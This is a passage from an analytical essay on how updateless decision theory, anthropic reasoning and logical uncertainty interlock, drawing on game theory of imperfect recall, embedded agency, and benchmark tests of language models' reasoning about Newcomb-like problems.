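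A conjecture can take the place of the digit. The following case extends Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher to pure mathematics, and its derivation is original rather than taken from a published source. Suppose the laws of physics are known, but how many observers they produce depends on an unproven conjecture. If the conjecture is true, there are a trillion times as many observers in the mathematician's situation as there are if it is false. The mathematical evidence gives odds of 1 to 999 for the conjecture, a probability of 0.1%. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the odds by the ratio of observers:

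(1/999) × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 10<sup>9</sup>.

A mathematician who follows SIA therefore has odds of about a billion to one in favour of the conjecture, without having proved anything. Suppose a computer search always finds a disproof if one exists, and has a one-in-a-million chance of reporting a spurious one if none exists. If it reports a disproof, her odds fall by a factor of a million, to about 1,000 to 1, so she is still 99.9% confident that the conjecture is true.

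An updateless agent can make the same bets without holding this belief. Let each observer buy, at price *x*, a ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true, and let there be *N* observers if it is false. For an agent that adds up everyone's gains, a policy of buying is worth

0.001 × 10<sup>12</sup>*N* × (1 − *x*) − 0.999 × *N* × *x*,

which is positive for any price up to about a billionth of a dollar below $1. The agent's probability for the conjecture stays at 0.1% throughout. An agent that averages the gains stops buying at a tenth of a cent.

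Logical induction supports the 0.1% answer. Suppose mathematicians had settled thousands of similar conjectures and one in a thousand had turned out true. If nothing else distinguished them, a logical inductor would eventually assign each new one a probability near 0.001, because the money its traders make or lose on a statement doesn't depend on how many observers would exist if it were true. A follower of SIA could reply that most observers would do badly if they bet at those odds. If each conjecture determined the population of its own region of a vast universe, the one region in a thousand with a true conjecture would contain nearly all the observers. This is the Sleeping Beauty disagreement over whether to count tosses or wakings, with conjectures in place of tosses and observers in place of wakings.

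She could also decline to apply SIA to mathematics because one of the two populations is impossible, rather than merely absent. But physicists could be unsure how many observers there are either because they do not know the laws or because they have not finished calculating what known laws imply. If she applied SIA only in the first case, she would need to explain why the reason for their uncertainty matters.

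### Choosing a policy before doing the calculations

Logical updatelessness is the proposal that an agent should treat the results of its own calculations the way UDT treats observations. Early in its thinking, the agent chooses a policy for what to do after each result it might reach, and then keeps to it. Such an agent pays Omega when the digit turns out to be even. The idea extends Nesov's 2009 remark to Dai that an agent does not "update" on its own mathematical computations. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai listed it among the open problems because it is not clear how to make it work.

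The most immediate difficulty is that an agent's early opinions about mathematics are bad. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call the "prior" of such an agent "terrible", because a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything. Suppose an agent at first assigns probability 1/2 to 91 being prime. Someone who knows that 91 = 7 × 13 could ask it for $100, saying that he would have paid it $10,000 if 91 had been prime, provided it was willing to pay the $100 otherwise. If the offer depended on a real coin, an honest person making it would risk having to pay the $10,000, but here he knows he never will. An agent that accepts such offers can lose money to anyone who knows where its early opinions were wrong.

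Policy selection, a compromise Demski had written about in 2017, has the agent think for a limited time, choose a policy, and then follow it while it continues to calculate. An agent that chooses too early relies on beliefs like the one about 91, while one that chooses too late has already computed the digit and will refuse to pay Omega. The time limit that suits a mugging with the 10,000th digit of pi may be far too short for a problem where a good policy depends on a long calculation. The agent would have to choose the limit using its beliefs at some stage of its thinking, but the limit was supposed to determine which stage's beliefs to use.

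### Commitment races

The difficulty is worse when several agents choose policies while predicting one another. Suppose two programs must divide $100. Each names the share it wants, and if the shares add up to more than $100, neither gets anything. If one program is certain to demand $90, the other does best by asking for $10, so each has an incentive to commit to $90 first. If both commit, they get nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem a commitment race in 2019.

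Even a small chance that the other program will give in is enough to start the race. Suppose each program can demand only $90 or $10, and one thinks the other will demand $10 with probability *c*. Demanding $90 is worth 90*c* dollars on average, and demanding $10 is worth $10 whatever the other does. The program therefore demands $90 if *c* is above 1/9, so two programs that each see a 12% chance of the other demanding $10 will both demand $90 and get nothing.

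When programs can read each other's code, the race depends on how much each one calculates, not on clock time. A program that fixes its demand at $90 after a short calculation is easy to predict. A program that thinks for longer can predict that demand, but its best reply is then to take the $10, so the extra thinking costs it money. Dai's list describes this as commitment races extending into "logical time", where being early means having calculated less.

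Logical updatelessness seems to offer a defence. The program that thinks longer can adopt a policy of refusing any share below $50, whatever it later predicts, and an opponent that foresees this has no reason to demand $90. But the opponent can also fix its demand without first predicting the other program, in the hope that others will predict the demand and give way. Each program can then gain by choosing earlier than the other. The earlier they choose, the less they know about mathematics, about each other, and about how likely they are to end up with nothing.

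### Which calculations should count?

Demski and his colleagues looked for a way to make an updateless agent use most of what it learns. They illustrated this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. Every degree of bias in the coin is equally likely in advance, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one.

Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then estimate the chance of heads from those tosses and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses the estimate is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. Now suppose that on tails Omega instead pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total chance that the agent would pay, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Consider any record of tosses that has probability *r*.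 On average, paying after that record gains 1/2 × *r* × $100 = $50*r* and costs at most $10*r*, so the agent should always pay, whatever the practice tosses were.

An updateless agent should therefore act on a piece of evidence if Omega's prediction also takes that evidence into account. It should also act on the evidence in Dai's urn, where its predictions after one draw had no effect on its score after a different one. If this held for calculations too, an agent could stop relying on bad early opinions, such as the one about 91, in every decision where nobody rewarded it for ignoring what it had since worked out.

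It is not clear how to carry this over, because a calculation is not an observation in the ordinary sense. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's full list of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible list. But at any time a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements, and a statement recording all those prices would be much longer than any statement it has priced. It therefore assigns no probabilities to the lists of beliefs it might hold later, and UDT needs those probabilities to compare policies.

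In unpublished work that Demski and his colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat proposed filling this gap with extra rules. Given that tomorrow's price list will be *Q*, the agent's probability for a statement must equal that statement's price in *Q*. Today's price must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the price of "the digit is even" is 0.5 today, the agent might expect it to be 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow with equal probability. Each day's change in prices is then an ordinary Bayesian update on the new prices.

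These rules are too weak by themselves. An agent could satisfy them by being certain that its prices would never change, and it would then have given probability zero to every change that occurred. The rules also don't determine what the agent should expect if it followed a particular policy, which UDT requires. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for such agents that Demski and his colleagues judged "not a very good one". They conjecture that further conditions would help, but have not proved that such conditions are enough. One of these, which Soto suggested, is that an agent confident that every number has some property should be equally confident about each particular number, even when the statement about that number is too long for it to have priced.

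### When does an updateless agent keep its own design?

The main results in *Understanding Trust* concern agents without logical uncertainty. They address the claim that made UDT attractive, that an updateless agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Demski and his colleagues knew of no published proof that UDT tiles, and gave several that they describe as sketches.

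The simplest argument that an agent has no reason to rewrite itself applies to the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes fairness, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. An environment that punished agents for being written in C++ would be unfair. For any policy in which a robot rewrites itself, there is another in which it only pretends to and then behaves as the rewritten robot would. By fairness, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers one that involves rewriting itself.

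Demski and his colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later self. A realistic agent does new thinking when it meets a new situation, and cannot predict beforehand what it will decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had argued that proofs should allow for this, and called the requirement the Vingean principle.

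Dai's original UDT, which chooses a response to one observation at a time, fits the principle better. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as the copies numbered 1 and 2 did, and an agent that expected to fail would want to become one that chooses whole policies. One proof therefore rules out such failures by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. Demski and his colleagues called this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

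Their most informative theorem replaces this assumption with several narrower ones.

- Each act of self-modification changes the response to exactly one observation and cannot force further modifications.
- Modifying a response is worth the same as already having the modified response.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT, though not which actions UDT will recommend.
- The agent expects that its best response to one observation would still be best if it took its other responses into account.
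- The agent expects a choice that it will make by maximising to turn out at least as well as the best option it can evaluate now.

The last assumption is demanding. Demski and his colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent that has not finished its calculations will often be wrong about this.

All the theorems also use a single probability distribution that stays the same from one decision to the next. This is reasonable if the agent learns only from observations, since UDT never conditions on them. But an agent that learns by calculating has different probabilities at each stage, and the theorems leave open which stage's probabilities it should use to judge its later selves. Demski and his colleagues regard the theorems as a first step and hope to prove a similar result for such agents.

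### Revising the starting point

Another repair, open-minded updatelessness, lets the agent change its starting point. As Anthony DiGiovanni describes it, the agent still aims for the policy that is best ex ante, but revises its plans as it improves its idea of what "best ex ante" means. In the original form, the agent can revise its plans when it discovers a hypothesis it had never considered or changes its principles for setting a prior. An agent that had never thought of Omega could, on hearing of it, ask what it would have planned if it had. This addresses the complaint that UDT makes sense only for an agent that foresaw every possible situation. It should also make commitment races less dangerous, because an agent would not remain bound by a demand it made before it understood whom it was bargaining with.

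DiGiovanni thinks the original form is still too narrow, and that agents should also accept any other improvement the wisest version of themselves would endorse. This is hard to specify in advance. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its earlier self would have wanted, and defines wisdom in terms of its current hypotheses and rules for setting priors. If it later concludes that rational beliefs need not take the form of a prior, it is stuck with a definition it no longer accepts.

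For mathematics, the proposal also has to distinguish improving the starting point from learning something the agent should ignore. Learning that 91 is not prime looks like correcting a mistake in the starting point, so an open-minded agent would not treat the possibility that 91 was prime as a reason to hand over $100. Learning that the 10,000th digit of pi is even looks more like seeing how a coin landed, so the agent would pay. Yet both are results of short calculations, and someone quick enough at arithmetic would find the digit as obvious as the factors of 91.

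## What could explain why the three problems interlock?

Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi raises questions about choice, unfinished calculations and whether the agent is inside somebody's prediction. Most of the other puzzles connect only two of the three problems, and the connections differ in strength. The table lists what each problem needs from each of the others. "One-way" means the problem needs nothing from the other, but the other depends on it.

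| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory needs anthropic reasoning | Avoidable in special cases | Ordinary choices involve no copying, prediction or memory loss. Where they do, an updateless agent can skip anthropic probabilities but has to decide how to count its copies. |
| Anthropic reasoning needs decision theory | Avoidable in special cases | A credence fixes no betting price without a decision rule, but people can argue about the credence without betting. |
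| Decision theory needs logical uncertainty | Unavoidable, except in simple cases such as exact copies | A limited agent has to estimate the results of calculations it has not finished, including other agents' decisions. |
| Logical uncertainty needs decision theory | One-way | Logical induction sets its prices without considering anyone's options. Reasoning about what would follow from a falsehood may be an exception. |
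| Anthropic reasoning needs logical uncertainty | Avoidable in special cases | The need arises only if the number of observers depends on an unfinished calculation. The standard puzzles state the number. |
| Logical uncertainty needs anthropic reasoning | One-way | The number of observers bears on a conjecture only for someone who applies SIA to mathematics. |

Decision theory therefore has strong links to both of the other problems, while anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty have little direct connection to each other. An explanation has to account for this difference.

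The first row also depends on which decision theory one holds. A participant in the discussion under *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* complained that UDT corrects some mistaken assumptions and then "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". On this view, UDT replaces a link to anthropic reasoning with a link to ethics. Dai himself wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that decision theory used to have one major open problem, the dispute over Newcomb's problem, and now has many more. This gives some reason to doubt that the links are early signs of a unified theory, because we would expect a successful unification to close questions.

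### Five explanations side by side

At least five explanations would account for some of the pattern, and several of them could be true together.

| Explanation | Why the problems interlock | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A common ability | All three call for skill at questions with no established method | Skill at one carries over to the others, and to philosophical problems about other subjects |
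| A shared subject | All three concern an agent that is part of the world it reasons about | The problems disappear together if the agent stands outside the world, and an answer to one restricts the answers to the others |
| Plain dependence | Choosing takes probabilities, as physics takes calculus | Links run mostly one way, and people can develop the tool without its user |
| Selection | A small group looked for one theory to cover a chosen list of puzzles | People outside the group find fewer links |
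| A general tendency | Philosophical problems touch one another whatever they are about | Other sets of three interlock about as much, and these three have many links to outside problems |

The least exciting of these explanations is plain dependence, in which solving one problem takes tools from another but the two remain separate. Newton needed calculus to describe the motion of the planets, but mathematicians later put calculus on a firm footing without learning anything about planets.

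### What game theorists found about forgetful players

The three problems are at least partly separable, because researchers have made progress without addressing all three at once. They developed logical induction separately from the other two problems, and Armstrong's anthropic decision theory handles identical copies without any account of logical uncertainty. Game theorists have gone further in treating choice and self-location together.

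Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree whose branches are possible moves. Points in the tree that the player cannot tell apart form an information set. A player has imperfect recall if she forgets something she once knew. She is absentminded if she can pass through the same information set twice in one play, as the driver does at his two junctions. Her strategy gives the probability of each action in each information set, and her expected payoff is a polynomial in those probabilities, such as the driver's 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*².

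*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) uses this translation to compare three standards for a strategy. The most demanding is that the strategy be the best ex ante, meaning that it maximises the polynomial. A weaker standard combines EDT with a halfer's beliefs. It requires that the player see no gain in changing her probabilities in any one information set, assuming that the change applies at every visit. The weakest combines CDT with a thirder's beliefs and requires that she see no gain in acting differently just this once. Every strategy that meets one standard also meets the weaker ones, but the reverse is not true.

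Their main example shows the gaps. At a junction, a player can go left, right or straight on. If she goes left, she returns to the junction without knowing she has been there before. Later she picks X or Y, having forgotten her route. She earns 5 for going left, then right, then picking X. She earns 1 for going right immediately and then picking Y, and nothing otherwise.

| Strategy | Average payoff | Satisfies a thirder who follows CDT | Satisfies a halfer who follows EDT |
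|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

The follower of CDT settles for nothing because no single change produces the 5, which takes one left turn and one right turn. The follower of EDT does better but may settle for 1, because she can improve only by changing what she does at both the junction and the final choice at once. Briggs had shown that these two pairings of credence and decision rule are safe from sure losses, but the example shows that they do not guarantee a good plan.

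Tewolde and colleagues also proved that the two weaker standards coincide in any game without absentmindedness. The dispute between thirders and halfers therefore matters in this setting only if a player can be in the same information set more than once. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes that possibility. It covers only games in which all players know how many moves have taken place whenever they act, so a driver in such a game would know which junction he was at.

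In all this work the player knows the whole game, so she is uncertain about where she is but not about mathematics. This is evidence that choice and self-location interlock even without logical uncertainty. It also counts against selection as an explanation of that link, because Piccione and Rubinstein were economists writing in 1997, twelve years before Dai proposed UDT, and were not looking for a theory to cover his list of puzzles.

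### The cost of calculating the best policy

A player who knows the whole game still has to work out what to do in it. If she has perfect recall, a program can find her best strategy in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. With imperfect recall the task is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve many problems that have no known efficient solution. Tewolde and colleagues showed that this holds even for games with one information set and at most three moves in a row.

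A limited agent that wants to follow the best ex ante policy may be unsure which policy that is, even if it has no facts left to observe. This logical uncertainty arises simply because the calculation is long. Plain dependence between the problems would produce this sort of link.

Game theorists have dealt with it without assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They accept a lower standard and look for faster methods. A strategy satisfies a thirder who follows CDT when no small change in its action probabilities improves the payoff to first order, so a program can look for one by repeatedly adjusting those probabilities to raise the payoff. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 61 problems. In some, examiners test an AI agent in simulation, and the agent cannot tell whether it is being tested or has acted before.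 A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished only on tiny problems. Regret matching, a technique from programs that play poker, usually found a strategy meeting the lower standard many orders of magnitude faster than standard step-by-step methods, with payoffs at least as high.

Other researchers still aim for the best strategy. In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) calculate a series of upper bounds on the payoff that converge to the true maximum. If the player is not absentminded, the series reaches the maximum in a finite number of steps, which depends on the number of information sets. For one class of games with well-behaved payoffs, a single step is enough.

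Forgetting causes a different difficulty when there are two players. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a footballer taking a penalty. She chooses a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. The goalkeeper can exploit any preference for one side, so a stable pair of strategies would require her to choose both sides equally often. But if she picks at random each time, her choices often clash, and she would do better to pick the same side both times, which the goalkeeper could then exploit. The game therefore has no stable pair of strategies, and deciding whether an imperfect-recall game has one is computationally hard. Dai lists as an open problem that game theory is more confusing under UDT than under CDT. Some of that confusion evidently comes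 from forgetting, whatever theory the players follow.

These results weaken the claim that the three problems must be solved together. They don't rule out a common core, because physicists also studied electricity and magnetism separately before unifying them. Progress has been slowest where the problems meet, in logical counterfactuals and in updatelessness about calculations. Dai noted in 2023 that he knew of no definitive solution to any problem on his list.

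### An agent inside its world

The most developed case for a shared subject is *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, which contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, so he may be unsure which game it is, but he knows what each one would do if he pressed a button. He doesn't have to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her own choice is one of the facts about it. Most theories of rational agents, including AIXI, describe an agent like Alexei.

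Emmy faces all three problems. Her mind is too small to work out everything that follows from what she knows. A world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, so she may not know which one she is. The copies also make it unclear where her actions end and the rest of the world begins, and therefore what would happen if she chose differently.

Demski and Garrabrant group logical uncertainty and anthropic reasoning under modelling the world from inside, and treat decision theory as a separate topic. Their other two topics are building successors that an agent can trust and keeping an agent's own parts from working against one another. They regard all four topics as parts of one concept, so the three problems should also have links to the other two topics. UDT provides at least one such link. It leaves the large search for the best whole policy to an earlier, less capable version of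 the agent, which raises the question of how a weaker agent can rely on a stronger successor.

We can test the explanation by giving Emmy Alexei's advantages one at a time. Suppose she has unlimited computing power but still lives inside the world. *Embedded Agency* discusses a model of such agents that uses reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015. If two agents try to predict each other by running each other's programs, neither calculation ever ends. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with access to the oracle can reason about one another, and the model assumes that they know every consequence of their beliefs. Emmy would have no logical uncertainty, but she could still have copies, and predictors could still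 respond to her choices.

If she is outside the world but has limited computing power, she cannot tell whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even, though nobody copies or predicts her. Likewise, Alexei would be in the absent-minded driver's position if he had a bad memory, even if he never entered his game.

The problems do not disappear together, because they come from several different limits. There is good reason to expect an agent that is part of the world to have all these limits, which explains why anyone designing a realistic agent would meet the three problems at once. It doesn't follow that one theory covers them. Demski and Garrabrant call their paper an informal survey of obstacles, and it offers no such theory. More formal work could change this. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that the commonly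 alleged failures of AIXI as an embedded agent really occur, concentrating on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. A proof that difficulties about choice, copies and calculation all follow from one assumption would be much better evidence for a shared subject than grouping them under one heading.

### Who chose the puzzles?

The heading also came after most of the problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe their topics as largely a reworking of the earlier research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. They say the two lists overlap because both came from asking which aspects of real-world optimisation seemed most confusing. This method will pick out some problems that are connected, because confusion about one can cause confusion about another, and others that are unrelated but confused the same people.

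UDT has a similar history. Dai introduced *Towards a New Decision Theory* as an attempt to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own into a theory less prone to paradox. His 2012 list of the problems that motivated it includes Sleeping Beauty, Newcomb's problem, logical uncertainty, the absent-minded driver, the doomsday argument and the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who wants one theory to handle all of these will discard any candidate that doesn't, so the surviving theory is bound to connect them. The connections in UDT would be stronger evidence of one underlying problem if Dai had aimed only at Newcomb's problem and found that the theory also changed the others.

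The same process may have selected the people who write about the connections. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai estimated that each time he moved from one topic to the next, 90–99% of the people who had followed him that far did not continue. At that rate, at most one in a hundred remains after two steps. Those who continue are presumably the most inclined to see each topic as leading to the next, and they have produced much of the literature that treats the three problems together.

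Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because philosophers posed most of the problems independently, and others had already found that self-location and choice affect each other. It is a better explanation for why logical uncertainty joined the other two. Philosophers had worked on unproven mathematical statements since the 1960s without connecting them to Sleeping Beauty, and nearly all the work that does so comes from people around LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But these people may have made the connection because they wanted to build agents, and builders cannot assume unlimited computing power.

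The three problems are also linked to many questions that no one groups with them. For example, the price Beauty should pay for a ticket depends on ethics and, if she is selfish, on personal identity. If such links pointed to a hidden core, that core would have to include ethics and personal identity, and perhaps much of the rest of philosophy. Someone who believes the three problems draw on a common ability may welcome this, since the ability is supposed to be general, but it also makes it less remarkable that these three interlock.

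### How much should the interlocking change anyone's mind?

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how little the interlocking can do for the idea of a common ability. Suppose someone is 30% confident that one general ability lies behind all three problems. She thinks that the problems would interlock with probability 0.9 if this were true. She gives 0.7 to their interlocking if it were false, because the four rival explanations also lead her to expect links. By Bayes' rule, her confidence after learning that they interlock should be

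(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27/0.76 ≈ 36%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.7. If problems without a common ability behind them interlocked only 30% of the time, the same discovery would raise her confidence to about 56%. Nobody has measured this rate, although knowing it would help most in deciding how seriously to take the argument.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

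Someone could estimate how often philosophical problems interlock by drawing sets of three at random from the contents of a philosophical encyclopedia. Readers who did not know the purpose would then judge which problems in each set need answers from which others, as in the table of six links. If most sets interlocked as much as these three problems do, that general tendency would be enough to explain why these three interlock.

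The selection explanation could be tested on people who have never heard of UDT. For example, programmers who write software for many interacting copies of one agent have practical reasons to care about prediction, self-location and limited computing time. If they kept needing answers to all three problems at once, Dai's choice of puzzles could not explain why.

If the problems are linked only by dependence, a better account of logical uncertainty should help with choice but leave the anthropic disputes unresolved. Logical induction fits this so far, since it supplies probabilities that a decision theory can use but gives no reason to prefer SIA to SSA. If the problems share a subject, an answer to one should also settle a disputed point in another without having been designed to. For instance, a theory of logical counterfactuals might turn out to fix how much weight an agent should give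 each of its copies. Infra-Bayesianism currently comes closest to such a result, though the preferences it implies for copied agents are hard to accept.

If the three problems interlock because they all draw on a common ability, then someone who gets better at them through practice should also get better at a question that shares neither their subject nor their tools, such as when it is right to break a promise. The other explanations do not predict this.

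## Would solving these problems produce a good philosophical reasoner, or must that ability be studied directly?

Suppose researchers had a decision theory free of known paradoxes, an agreed way to reason about copies, and sensible probabilities for unfinished calculations. An agent built on these results might still make no progress on a question they don't cover, such as whether insects matter morally. Anyone who wanted good philosophical reasoners, human or artificial, would then have to develop that ability some other way. They might get further by practising on particular questions, or by training a machine on examples of good reasoning, than by studying the ability itself.

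### Can a formal theory capture good reasoning?

In *My take on agent foundations* (2018), the LessWrong author zhukeepa defended the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes decision theory and logical uncertainty. On this view, the theories are useful because they specify what good reasoning is, which lets people check whether a system such as a neural network reasons well. zhukeepa considered it a mistake to expect MIRI to build an AI out of a decision theory module and a logical induction module.

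Logical induction was zhukeepa's main example. An "epistemic pit" is a mistaken way of thinking that a reasoner never gets out of. Zhukeepa suggested that these pits correspond exactly to patterns in a market's prices that a trader could exploit forever. Meeting the logical induction criterion would then be the same as avoiding epistemic pits.

This is plausible for mistakes that somebody can bet against. But for many philosophical claims, such as "Sleeping Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3", no list of theorems will ever contain the claim or its negation. If we added such a claim to the market, a share in it would never pay out. The criterion requires its price to converge, but the price could settle at 0.2 in one logical inductor and 0.9 in another without either being exploitable.

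Dai objected in the comments that solving every open problem on MIRI's agenda would still not enable it to create a philosophically competent AI. He thought the research would improve a system's general rationality rather than its philosophical competence. Zhukeepa replied that general rationality, philosophical competence and metaphilosophical competence blur into one another, so that enough of any one brings the others. On this account, philosophy is like a science in which the data are our intuitions about what a concept should mean, which are very sparse and noisy, and the hypotheses are definitions. Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction fits this description well.

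Dai found this plausible but was not convinced. Someone might discover an algorithm for doing philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently. A machine might work out what rationality requires but have no motive to act on it, like a robot whose philosophy module is connected only to a loudspeaker. He also suggested that philosophical competence might be "a vector instead of a scalar", meaning a set of separate skills instead of one quantity, though he thought that enough philosophical competence would probably bring competence at metaphilosophy too. Finally, he asked where intuitions come from. People's intuitions differ, and having good ones seems to be a part of philosophical competence that rationality doesn't supply.

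But the example of logical induction favours Dai. Garrabrant and colleagues collected intuitions, decided which ones to give up, and invented a definition to fit the rest. A logical inductor only sets prices for statements that someone else has put into a formal language. So the solution to a philosophical problem need not be capable of the reasoning that produced it.

### An agent that cannot doubt its own prior

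In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai gave a reason to think that a highly intelligent agent could have no philosophical ability. His example is an agent that maximises expected utility, updates by conditioning, and starts from the universal prior. This prior gives some weight to every computer program that could be producing the agent's observations, with more weight on shorter programs. Dai argued that such an agent could never realise that the prior was wrong.

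For example, suppose the agent finds a box that can tell whether any given program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. After a million correct answers, a person might conclude that the box does something no computer can. The agent gave this hypothesis a probability of zero at the start, and conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero. The agent will keep finding programs that reproduce the answers so far, and may predict the next answer well, but it will never reach the person's conclusion.

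A commenter under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested that a Bayesian agent could have something like philosophical confusion. After a thousand heads in a row, the agent is nearly certain that the coin always lands heads. A single tail spreads the agent's probability over more possibilities, which gives it a reason to explore. But this works only if the agent's hypotheses include the truth, and in Dai's example they don't.

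Dai added that the agent could not see that updating is sometimes a mistake. If it rewrote itself in anticipation of Omega's offers, it would behave as UDT recommends only in situations it could foresee, and it would do so without judging that its old principle was wrong.

UDT does not remove the difficulty, because its agent also keeps the weights in its code forever. Open-minded updatelessness would let the agent revise them, but the agent would need a standard for telling improvements from other changes, and someone has to do the philosophical work of developing that standard.

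Dai's argument shows that a mind can in principle be intelligent without being good at philosophy. Whether this happens in practice depends on why people have philosophical ability, which puzzled him because it would have done little for our foraging ancestors. He thought that nearly all minds might have it, with utility maximisers as odd exceptions, that evolution might have produced it as a side effect, or that humans might have been lucky. If nearly all minds have it, capable AI systems should acquire it without anyone studying it.

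### What language models can already do

Tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, provide some evidence. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes three such tests from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the AI company Anthropic.

One of them, DTBench, consists of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which someone has predicted the agent's behaviour or the agent deals with near copies of itself. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. An objectively correct answer exists for 407 of them, and the other 130 ask for opinions on matters that decision theorists dispute, such as whether to take one box. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

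Another test, LMCA, measures how well a model judges arguments. It has 560 short texts that each defend a position, on topics including decision theory, philosophy and the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument on its strength, its correctness and five other scales. A model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and theirs. The experts do not agree perfectly, which limits how high a model can score, and Epoch AI gives the estimated ceiling as about 85.

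The third test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's answers are consistent. If one copy of a model estimates the probability of A and another estimates the probability of A and B together, the second estimate should not be higher.

The index combines the tests, with 60% of the weight on judging arguments and 20% on each of the others. The highest achievable score is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. If it did about as well as Fable 5 on the decision theory questions, it lost less than one of the 17 missing points there and nearly all of the rest on judging arguments and staying consistent. Near-perfect knowledge of what follows from each decision theory has evidently not produced equally good judgement of arguments.

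The comparison has weaknesses. Emery Cooper, who also checked the DTBench answers, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so the score mostly measures agreement with one careful person, and a model with better judgement than Cooper would lose points for disagreeing. The gap may also be temporary, since scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling for judging arguments in about a year.

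Models that do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models and found a single general factor behind their scores on ten benchmarks. This factor may not reflect a common ability, because newer models usually have more data, more computing power and better training than older ones, which would raise all their scores together even if the skills were unrelated. Haznitrama and colleagues also note that the same models struggle with tasks that people find trivial.

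Informal experiments suggest that skill at one puzzle doesn't carry over smoothly even to closely related ones. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) reports the answers of seven leading models. All of them took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave heads a probability of 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty. Most also chose to smoke when a gene causes both smoking and cancer, as FDT recommends. Each model answered only a few times, and small changes in wording altered its stated confidence.

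The experimenter then reduced the million dollars in the opaque box to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010. Two models switched to taking both, but a third, Grok 4, calculated about the same values and still took one box. Under both EDT and FDT, switching is better unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, although the post describes Grok's answer as the more principled one. Grok seems to have kept the familiar answer even though its own calculation no longer supported it.

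*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma less often than they took one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have much the same structure. If the gap holds up in larger tests, some of the models' success on Newcomb's problem comes from knowing the puzzle.

A harder test would use the connections between the problems. Briggs showed that a thirder who takes one box because she follows EDT can be offered bets that are certain to lose her money. A model that could notice this conflict between its own answers, and decide which to give up, would be closer to doing philosophy than one that only chose the right option for each puzzle.

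### Dai's case for studying philosophy itself

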